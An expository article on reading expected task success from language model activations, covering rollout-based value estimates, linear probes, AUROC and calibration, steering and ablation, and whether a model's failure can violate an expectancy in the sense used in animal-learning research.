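# Internal representations of expected task success in language models and reasoning models

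## Expected success as a quantity, and how it is read from a model

When a language model attempts a task with a checkable outcome, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise, it has some probability of succeeding. Researchers can estimate that probability before the attempt ends by examining the numbers the model computes internally, asking the model how confident it is, or training a second network to score the unfinished work. The term *success signal* covers any information in the internal numbers that predicts whether the current attempt will succeed, whether or not the model uses it. An expectancy, as the term is used in research on animal learning, has to meet stricter criteria, and a success signal may not meet them.

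### A language model as a policy

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vectors at each layer are the model's *activations*, or hidden states. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

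Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Kazei (2026) studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Each layer outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers for every token of text. Including the vector that enters the first layer, each token has 29 vectors, or nearly 60,000 numbers.

A model that always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces the same text each time it gets the same question, but if it instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it may get the question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

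A reasoning model has had further training that leads it to write out its working at length before it answers. The working from one attempt is called a *trace*, and it can be very long. For example, Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, allowed two small models up to 16,384 tokens per problem. The model does a lot of computation while writing a trace, and its chance of success can rise and fall along the way.

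The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. A *policy* gives a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably. Chance enters only through the choice of token. That choice fully determines the next state, because the new token is added to the end of the text, as *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains.

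A "state" in this sense is a piece of text, unlike a "hidden state", which is a vector of activations. Some experimental models, like the one Liang and Pan (2026) analyzed in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, do some of their reasoning in vectors they never turn into words. For those models, the text so far is only part of the state.

### Value, rollouts and prediction error

The *value* of a state is the reward the policy can expect from there:

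V(s) = E[r | s]

On checkable tasks the reward r is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Writing out the expectation gives

V(s) = 1 × P(r = 1 | s) + 0 × P(r = 0 | s) = P(r = 1 | s)

so the value is the probability of success. (In general, reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps and may discount later ones. With one reward at the end and no discounting, the sum reduces to this.) When s contains only the question, V(s) is the model's success rate on that question. When s includes part of a trace, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, call it the *continuation value*: the probability that a continuation sampled from that point ends in a correct answer.

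Value depends on the question, the policy and the conditions the policy works under, including the length limit. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reran a test on school mathematics problems with a higher limit. When the model could write at most 224 tokens, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct, and with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could parse were correct. Many of the earlier failures were answers that the limit had cut off.

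Computing V(s) exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible continuation. Estimating it is easy because the state is only text, so an experimenter can feed any unfinished answer back into the model repeatedly and let it continue. Each completion is called a *rollout*, and the share of correct rollouts estimates V(s). If 6 of 8 rollouts end correctly, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75. *VinePPO* (2024) bases a training method on these estimates.

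Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate were 0.5, six or more of eight rollouts would succeed with probability 0.14, as Bulut points out, and three or more of four with probability 0.31. Bulut therefore took 148 ambiguous cases, in which one to three of four rollouts had succeeded, and increased the number of rollouts to eight for each. At most two of the eight succeeded in 55 cases, at least six in 38, and three to five in the other 55. Some of the intermediate rates therefore look real, and not just an effect of small samples. More rollouts would settle more cases, but they cost money. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, drew 50 per question from small models and only 5 from the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Estimating the success rate directly from the activations would need no rollouts once the method was in place, which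 is much of its practical appeal.

*Prediction error*, also called temporal-difference (TD) error, is the change in value from one step to the next, or at the end the gap between the reward and the last value:

δₜ = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁), and finally δ = r − V(s_last)

Suppose a problem starts at 0.50, a good first paragraph lifts the value to 0.75, a sign error in the second drops it to 0.125, and the answer is wrong. The prediction errors are

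0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25; 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625; 0 − 0.125 = −0.125

The prediction errors add up to −0.50, the final reward minus the starting value. The sum always equals this difference because the intermediate values cancel. Exact values have an average prediction error of zero from any state, because V(s) already averages over everything that could come next. If the estimates fall on average over many attempts, the initial estimates were too high.

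In practice, both values in the subtraction are estimated from rollouts, so the difference contains noise from both. If the true value stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses eight rollouts, an apparent change of 0.25 is not unusual. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, estimated prediction errors at paragraph breaks and kept only those larger than 0.3 in absolute value. A critic, a network trained alongside the policy, also estimates V(s), as *TPPO* (2026) notes. Some process reward models, which score the steps of a partial solution, have a similar target.

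### Training and testing a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes it as a function g that maps f_l(x), the activations of model f at layer l on input x, to the property z. The model stays fixed. Here z is whether the model's answer turns out to be correct.

One of the simplest recipes comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They gave a model a trivia question and saved its activations at the question's last token, before it had written anything. Then they let it answer and graded the answer. Over thousands of questions this produced one pile of vectors from questions the model got right and another from questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w = μ_right − μ_wrong, is a direction in the space of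 activations. A new vector h gets a score according to how far along that direction it lies, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

If each question's activations were two numbers instead of several thousand, the average might be (3, 1) for questions the model gets right and (1, 1) for those it gets wrong. Then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (2, 1). A question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, so it falls on the "right" side. The 4 doesn't affect the score because the two averages have the same second coordinate.

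Reading expected success from a model's activations requires choosing a layer and a token position. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer and found that early layers did poorly and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried several token positions near the end of the prompt. The labels can be success rates from rollouts or single outcomes, right or wrong, in which case a logistic regression turns the activations into a probability. Xu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network to minimize its own prediction errors from step to step, which ties each output to the next one instead of directly to the final result.

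A probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training examples, so it has to be tested on held-out questions. All attempts at the same question must go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising the question. Kirin reports having made a version of this mistake in an earlier paper, where each source item produced several rows and a random split scattered them across both sets, which inflated the results. Many studies use cross-validation, dividing the questions into, say, five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth and rotating.

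It also helps to know how well a classifier could predict success without the activations. Kazei trained baseline classifiers on only the question's wording, length and subject, and counted only the margin by which a probe beat the best baseline.

### AUROC and calibration

The usual metric for a probe is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A probe at chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail". Suppose two successful attempts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failed ones score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

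The choice of pairs matters a good deal. When the two attempts in a pair come from different questions, a score can rank them correctly just by tracking which question is harder. Bulut found that a difficulty estimate that ignored the trace reached an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A score that depends only on the question always ties two attempts at the same question, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. Comparing attempts within a question is therefore the cleaner test of whether a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

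AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the example leaves it at 0.83, though the scores would then be badly wrong as probabilities. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the attempts it rates at 80% succeed. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between prediction and frequency after grouping similar predictions. If a probe gives 60 attempts a probability of 0.9 and 45 of them succeed, the gap is 0.15. If it gives another 40 attempts a probability of 0.3 and 14 succeed, the gap is 0.05. Weighting by group size, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A probe that gives every attempt the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate successes from failures.

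### Steering and ablation

Probing leaves the model alone. To find out whether a pattern in the activations does anything, researchers change it and watch the output.

*Steering* adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

where v is the direction, scaled to length one, and α sets how hard to push and which way. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, steered the model Qwen3-8B along a direction meant to track whether its current approach was working. Pushing towards "working" made it double back less often on competition mathematics problems, and pushing the other way made it double back more.

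An effect like that shows that the direction influences behaviour, but it can be hard to tell what the direction represents. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B along a direction associated with refusing to answer, using questions the model had been answering wrongly. Steering could make the model open with refusal wording every time, but only about a third of those openings led to actual refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations led to refusals at the same rate. In this case, steering seems to have changed little beyond the opening words.

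*Ablation* removes or zeroes part of the activations to see what stops working. Xu and colleagues zeroed the 1% of coordinates in one early layer that their value probe weighted most heavily. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing a random 1% instead left accuracy at 77.0%, a comparison they needed because any damage might hurt a model. Xu and colleagues still call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

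### The probe's estimate and the model's

A probe trained on outcomes produces the probe's estimate of success, given the activations. The model need not be making any such estimate.

Whether an answer is correct depends on how it compares with the world, and a model can produce answers without representing that comparison. A probe may still predict the model's failures rather well. For example, suppose a model's training data stops at the end of 2024 and it gets most questions about 2025 wrong. Its activations will almost certainly contain the year, since it needs the year to make sense of the question. A probe can then learn that 2025 goes with wrong answers, even if nothing in the model links the date to failure. This is a concern with real data, since Qwen3-1.7B was right on 47.3% of Kazei's questions about matters from before its training cutoff and 19.5% of those about later ones.

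*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the general result behind the example. Under a mild assumption, a model's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence does. It is therefore not very surprising that a property can be decoded, although it may still be interesting that a simple probe is enough. Belinkov describes probes that recovered properties of no use for the task the model had learned. Kirin compares a probe to a stethoscope, which picks up outside sounds that the patient may not hear. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter standard, which it credits to Harding, that requires the system to use the information to perform its task. Steering and ablation can give evidence about whether the system does this, unlike a high AUROC.

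The probe's estimate is not guaranteed to equal V(s) either. With enough data, training on outcomes moves a probe towards E[r | h], the success rate among attempts with the same activations. As Subhnil and colleagues point out, this equals the value only if the activations keep everything in the text so far that affects the result. The probe's design also matters. They trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, with different labels and training schedules. They then compared the probes' scores on failed traces that a single step had made unrecoverable and failed traces that could still have been rescued at every point checked. One probe scored the unrecoverable trace higher in 76% of pairs, the other in only 40%. If the model has an estimate of its own success that ranks these failures, at most one of the two probes orders them correctly.

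## What an expectancy is and what it takes to violate one

In research on animal learning, an expectancy is a learned internal state in which an animal anticipates a particular outcome, usually a reward. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in the 1920s that animals learn expectancies and that these drive their behaviour. He could not measure an expectancy in a rat's brain, the way researchers now read success signals from a model's activations, so he had to infer it from the rat's behaviour. One of the best ways to do this was to change the reward without warning.

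### Missing and disappointing rewards

In 1928 O. L. Tinklepaugh, who worked in Tolman's laboratory, hid a piece of banana while a monkey watched, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. Monkeys ordinarily accept lettuce, although they prefer banana. These monkeys refused it and even behaved aggressively towards the experimenter, according to *Frustrative nonreward* (2026), in which Green, Leibenluft and colleagues review the century of research since Tolman's first work on expectancy. That same year, in the same laboratory, M. H. Elliott switched rats from wet cereal to sunflower seeds, which rats will usually eat, and the rats rejected the seeds.

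Later experiments added a comparison group. Rats that have had a 32% sugar solution for ten sessions drink far less when it drops to 4% than rats that have only ever had 4%, then catch up over the next few sessions. Both groups are offered the same solution after the drop, so the difference must come from what they had before. Green and colleagues separate plain nonreward, in which an animal expects nothing and gets nothing, from frustrative nonreward, the reaction to a reward that falls short of an expected one.

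In 1952, Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel measured how rats react to a missing reward, an experiment Amsel recounts in *The Origin of the "Frustration Effect"* (1991). Two straight runways lay end to end with a food box after each, so a rat had to pass through the first box to reach the second runway. Hungry rats first found food in both boxes. Then Amsel and Roussel left the first box empty on a random half of the test runs. The rats ran the second runway faster after an empty box than after a full one, and Amsel took the extra speed as a measure of frustration.

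A simpler explanation is that rats slow down just after eating. Green and colleagues describe experiments in which food and no food were equally common, but a signal for food came before the food was withheld. The animals still sped up. Another experiment varied the pause between the two stages. The effect appeared with a 2-second pause and vanished as the pause approached 20 seconds, partly because responses after a missing reward slowed down and partly because responses after a reward sped up. Both explanations seem to be partly right, so the missing food probably has a smaller effect than double-runway results suggest.

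### Two accounts of what the animal has learned

*Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish, 1946) distinguishes expectancy from habit by testing what a rat does when its familiar path to food is blocked and several new paths are open. The rat expects food at location L if it takes the new path that points straight there. It isn't enough that a hungry rat runs down a path that has led it to food at L, because a psychologist who thinks rats learn only responses to stimuli could call this a response tendency.

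Fifty-six rats learned a route that crossed a round table, ran through an alley and made several turns before it reached the food. On the test day a barrier closed the alley, and twelve long new paths radiated from the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took the path that ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the twelve, four or five would have taken that path. Only 9% took either of the two paths closest to the familiar one.

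The rats may have just been running towards the light, since a lamp had stood behind the food throughout. Tolman and colleagues replied that the paths ten degrees to either side faced the lamp at nearly the same angle, yet only five rats took them. That is a fair reply, but almost two-thirds of the rats still took other paths, which Tolman and colleagues attributed to too little training.

They explained what they meant by an expectation with a human example. Someone who reads and believes a sign that there is bread in the kitchen expects bread there, but that expectation isn't tied to any single response. A person who isn't hungry may do nothing, and a hungry one will take whatever route leads to the kitchen from where they are.

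Amsel worked in the rival stimulus-response tradition and built an expectancy out of conditioned responses, modeled on the psychologist Clark Hull's "fractional anticipatory goal response." After a rat has eaten at the end of a runway enough times, the runway itself evokes the parts of eating that don't need food, such as salivation, and the sensations from these responses influence how it runs. In *Frustration Theory* (1992), Amsel defined primary frustration as a temporary state that results when an animal has a reward expectancy and its response goes unrewarded. The surrounding cues then become linked to frustration, so the rat anticipates it and slows down. If food still arrives on some runs, the rat learns to keep going despite the anticipated frustration, which is how *Frustration Theory* explains why animals persist when their rewards have been irregular. Amsel called the whole process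 dispositional learning and likened it to dispositional memory, as opposed to representational memory.

Tolman's account requires a state that holds information about the goal separately from any particular response. The state has to combine with the animal's hunger and position to produce behaviour the animal has never practised. Amsel's account needs only a learned response to familiar cues and a distinct reaction when the reward doesn't follow. A language model could satisfy Amsel's account if certain prompts regularly evoked a success signal and failure then produced a characteristic change in the activations. To satisfy Tolman's account as well, the signal would have to guide different behaviour in different situations, for example by leading the model to abandon a method on one problem and ask for help on another.

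### When decodable information counts as a representation

Tolman held that a rat has an internal state about the location of food. Philosophers disagree over what makes an internal state be about anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts their views into three levels. At the most permissive level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter view also requires the information to bear on the system's goals or come in a format the system could use. The strictest view requires the system to actually use the information.

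A failure can violate an expectancy only if the expectancy can be wrong. A state that merely carries information about an outcome, in the sense of correlating with it, doesn't meet this condition, because a correlation can't be wrong about a single case. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The person reaches left for an object on the right, and it's natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their brain states correlate with the scene just as well as anyone else's do.

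Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes room for error explicitly. Suppose a model performs some task, and consider the pattern of activations that it produces across the task's inputs. Harding suggests that the pattern represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
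- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations for a given input could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding's example of misrepresentation is a language model that wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb, which in Harding's terms means its activations lead the later layers to process the word as they would a verb. Similarly, a success signal would misrepresent if the rest of the network responded as it does when success is likely, and the attempt then failed. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

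*Representation in large language models* rejects the misrepresentation criterion and also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes the account less general. It points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a task. These are reasonable objections to a general theory, but Harding's version is more useful for expectancies, because it must be possible for an expectancy to be wrong, and an attempt at a problem already comes with a task.

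*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four stricter requirements for a state that works like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The state should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence doesn't change the result and a sentence and its negation don't both come out true. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for cities and for numbers. And the model should use it as one uses a belief.

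To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation, they imagine asking it whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. An experimenter then shifts the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the representation. Such tests are harder for beliefs than for grammar. Changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make a model prefer "is" to "are", but the effect of changing a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, because true beliefs are useful to both honest speakers and deceivers.

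An expectancy doesn't need all of these properties. Coherence would matter if researchers wanted to treat a success signal as a full belief about the model's prospects, with probabilities for success and failure that add up to one. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a convenience for whoever does the measuring. A rat could expect food in a runway and water in a cage through separate mechanisms, and both would be expectancies.

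### An argument in five premises

The animal research and the philosophical standards together suggest an argument that failure can violate a language model's expectancy. It has five premises, each of which states one condition on an expectancy:

1. Before the outcome, the model's activations carry a success signal.
2. The signal concerns the model's own success, and not just the difficulty of the task or cues in the visible text.
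3. The model uses the signal.
4. The outcome reaches the model, and the model compares it with the signal.
5. The outcome counts as good or bad relative to a goal of the model.

If an expectancy is a success signal that meets these conditions, then a failure violates the model's expectancy whenever the signal had predicted success. The same signal in the same model has to meet all the conditions. Suppose one signal predicts success before the model starts to write but has no effect on anything, and another, halfway through the trace, makes the model check its work but is unrelated to whether it will succeed. Neither signal is an expectancy, even if the model has both.

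Premise 1 could be trivial. Baker and colleagues note that the retina's output contains enough information to identify the objects in view, but the brain has to process it much further before it can use that information. Similarly, a powerful enough probe could itself compute a model's chances of success from activations that merely encode the question. Researchers usually address this by using only simple probes, especially linear ones, reasoning that later layers could easily read the same information. This makes the premise more substantial, although there is no sharp line between reading a quantity and computing it.

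The obvious worry about premise 2 is that a success probe might detect something that correlates with success, such as a question's date or length. Herrmann and Levinstein found this problem in probes for truth. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negations. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data.

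Researchers can separate a model's own success from general difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question, or by using questions that one model answers correctly and another gets wrong. To satisfy Premise 2, the signal only needs to follow this model's results where they differ from other models' results, so the model doesn't need a concept of itself.

As for premise 3, a model can contain a signal without using it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a finding that researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorize it. Steering and ablation can test whether a model uses a signal, but with a success signal it is hard to know what change to expect. A model that anticipated failure might work harder or give up, and either could be a sensible use of the signal.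 Rats also respond in different ways, running faster in the double runway when a reward is missing but drinking less when a sugar solution is weaker.

Premise 4 is false in many ordinary uses of language models, where the conversation ends after the model answers and the grade goes to a researcher, not to the model. During training, the reward goes to the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, and the activations from the attempt may be gone by then. The premise is more plausible for a model working as an agent that runs code and reads an error message. Attention lets the model use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so the success signal from before the code ran could still be available when the message arrives.

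A model can respond to an error message without comparing it with an expectation. The word "failed" might have the same effect whatever the model had anticipated. As the sugar experiment suggests, one could test this by giving the model the same failure message after a high internal signal of expected success and after a low one. If the model compares the message with its expectation, its response should depend on the earlier signal even when everything else is the same. Such a controlled comparison is difficult, because problems that evoke high and low signals tend to differ in many other ways.

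Premise 5 raises the question of whose goal it is. The user and the company that trained the model both want it to give correct answers, but that doesn't show that the model has this goal. Harding attaches to each task a measure of how good the outputs are, which can show that a model has done badly at the task but not that it has done badly by its own standards. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that one can offer a language model a bet, but it is unclear whether it would care about the money.

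The most promising reply is that a goal is whatever a system's behaviour has come to serve through selection or learning. Harding draws on an account of this kind by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, but points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives. A model that has learned only to predict text does well when it continues a bad student's essay with a bad student's mistake. Later training may reward correct answers instead. A wrong answer could therefore be a success by one stage's standard and a failure by another's, so premise 5 needs evidence about what the finished model pursues.

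### A bookmaker, a fuel gauge and a chess engine

A bookmaker's odds on a runner do not meet the own-success condition, because they estimate the runner's success and not the bookmaker's. Odds of 3 to 1 against imply a 25% chance of winning, ignoring the bookmaker's margin. The bookmaker sets the odds before the race, uses them and learns the result. If the favourite falls, this may violate the bookmaker's expectation about the race and still please the bookmaker. Any outside estimate of a model's chances also fails the condition, including a probe's, however accurate it is. But if the runner saw the odds, believed them and set off at a slower pace, the same number would become part of how the runner anticipates and runs the race.

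A fuel gauge that the driver never reads carries information about whether the car will reach its destination, in a format anyone could use, but it has no effect on the journey. Baker and colleagues allow for this kind of state, which is useful and usable but plays no causal role. Disconnecting the gauge would show that it has no effect, since the car would go just as far. Draining the tank would be a bad test, because the needle would drop and the car would stop, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the needle drives the car. Ablation in a language model carries the same risk if it removes something the model needs along with the success signal.

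A chess engine is a harder case. Many engines score a position on the assumption that both sides will play well, so the score would be much the same if a weaker player took over. Such a score probably doesn't concern the engine's own success. But some engines learn to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, and their estimates predict the results of their own games. Suppose such an engine estimates its chance of winning at 0.70 and then makes a move that turns out to be a blunder. After the opponent's reply, the estimate falls to 0.25.

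The estimate of 0.70 came before the outcome and concerned the engine's own prospects. The engine uses such estimates to choose its moves. The new board position shows that its prospects have worsened, and a few lines of code are enough to compare the new estimate with the old one. Some chess programs compare successive scores and take longer over the next move if the score has dropped. Training has shaped the engine to pursue winning. On a functional reading, then, the blunder violates an expectancy, and the fall of 0.45 is a negative prediction error.

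An expectancy in this sense seems to be a modest thing that fairly simple software can have. If the outcome has to be the result of the game, a program that stops at checkmate never receives it, but it is easy to feed the result back in and have the program adjust its play in the next game. One could also demand more flexibility, in the spirit of Tolman, but the engine already handles positions it has never encountered.

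Few people think a chess engine minds losing, and the case for frustration in rats rests on more than a mismatch between expected and actual reward. Green and colleagues report that unexpected drops in reward raise stress hormones in animals, and that infusing the anti-anxiety drug diazepam into the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, eliminates the reaction to weaker sugar water. They cite such evidence in treating frustration as a negative emotion. None of the five conditions corresponds to this evidence. To show that a violated expectancy matters morally, one would also have to argue that the system has experiences or some other kind of welfare, and that the violation makes things go worse for it. Theories that tie prediction error to happiness try to supply part of that argument, but those theories would themselves need defending.

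## Predictions of success before the model starts to answer

A model could first anticipate its success on a question at the last token of the prompt, when it has processed the whole question but has not yet generated any of its answer. If a probe can predict success from the activations at that token, the model meets the first condition for an expectancy. The second condition, that the signal concerns the model's own success and not just the question's difficulty, is much harder to establish.

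### Training a model to predict what it knows

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained an extra output on the model to predict the share that were correct. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "know" and 10 times labelled "don't know". On new trivia questions, the P(IK) of a 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated and separated questions the model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

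P(IK), the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer, also depended on the contents of the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question.

The predictions were less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. With training on trivia alone, the AUROC was 0.687 for writing Python functions and 0.624 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Training on three more kinds of task raised the GSM8K AUROC to 0.752, even though none of them was GSM8K.

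Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the new output, so their result shows what a model can learn to predict about itself and is weaker evidence that a model already contains this prediction without such training. They also credit Owain Evans with pointing out that a model's success rate can differ from what it knows. A model that picks at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three-quarters of the time, even if it doesn't know what "composite" means. This distinction matters less for an expectancy, which only has to concern success.

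### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters without modifying them. For each model, they used trivia questions to compute a direction, the difference between average activations before right and wrong answers, and then tested it on other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question text, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model produces to summarize a text's meaning. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

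| Test questions | Direction in the activations | Classifier on question text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier did better than the direction for five of the six models, so the wording of a question is enough to predict success fairly well. On the other factual questions, the direction did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. The direction also usually predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own competence that the text embeddings lack. That may be right, but an embedding built to capture meaning could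 discard information that any language model would represent, such as how famous a person is, so another language model's activations would be a fairer comparison.

The direction trained on trivia was close to useless on GSM8K, where a classifier based on it reached about 50% accuracy. A classifier based on a direction trained on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67%. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about success on word problems, but along a different direction.

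Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that drew this reply were at the extreme low end of the direction, below those that the models attempted and got wrong. For one model, questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, which it answered correctly, were at the high end. This fits the idea that the direction measures confidence. However, "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer in the training data, so the direction may partly reflect whether the model is about to decline to answer.

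### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues asked whether a model's activations reflect how hard a problem is for people or for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, each with a difficulty rating calculated from the students' results. They trained one linear probe to predict this rating and another to predict the model's success rate. To score the probes, they used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

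The probes predicted human difficulty better than the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate. A baseline that used only the words in the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success rate. Question length did worse, at 0.15 for human difficulty and 0.19 to 0.30 for the success rate. The activations therefore provide some predictive information beyond the problem's wording.

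GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lets users set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that as effort rose from low to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the average AUROC for predicting whether a majority vote of five answers would be correct fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76. Between low and high effort, the AUROC also fell from 0.68 to 0.58 for the word baseline and from 0.62 to 0.46 for question length.

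The results look quite different across test sets. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of problems, but the accuracies come from only one of them, MATH.

| AUROC | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | High effort, non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

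On MATH, the probe predicted success just as well at high effort as at low effort. About four-fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. At high effort the model solved 28 of them, so the AUROC depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. The non-linear probe's apparent recovery depends on the same two problems, and it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

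The AMC problems are better evidence that the forecast weakens, because the test set has 2,975 of them. Accuracy on these problems rose from 60.3% to 83.7%, while the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691. The correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40, and was only 0.11 for the non-linear probe at high effort.

At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty ratings did. This shows that the probe picks up more than how hard the problems are for humans. Lugoloobi and colleagues also conclude that models encode a model-specific notion of difficulty, but different language models might fail on the same problems, and comparing a model with students can't rule this out.

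### How far difficulty alone can go

In this invented example, two models, A and B, each attempt 50 easy and 50 hard questions. A probe gives every easy question a score of 0.9 and every hard question 0.2.

| Questions | Probe's score | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 0.9 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 hard | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Model A gets 45 easy and 10 hard questions right, which makes 55 successes and 45 failures, or 2,475 pairs. In 1,800 of these pairs (45 × 40) the success is easy and the failure hard, so the probe ranks them correctly. It ties 625 pairs and gets 50 wrong. Its AUROC is

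(1,800 + 625/2) / 2,475 ≈ 0.85

The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since A gets 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right. All of this is also true for B, so the probe has learned nothing specific to either model. On the 30 questions where exactly one model is right, A's successes and failures contain the same mix of easy and hard questions, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same on every attempt at a question, so comparing attempts doesn't help. Researchers have to compare models instead.

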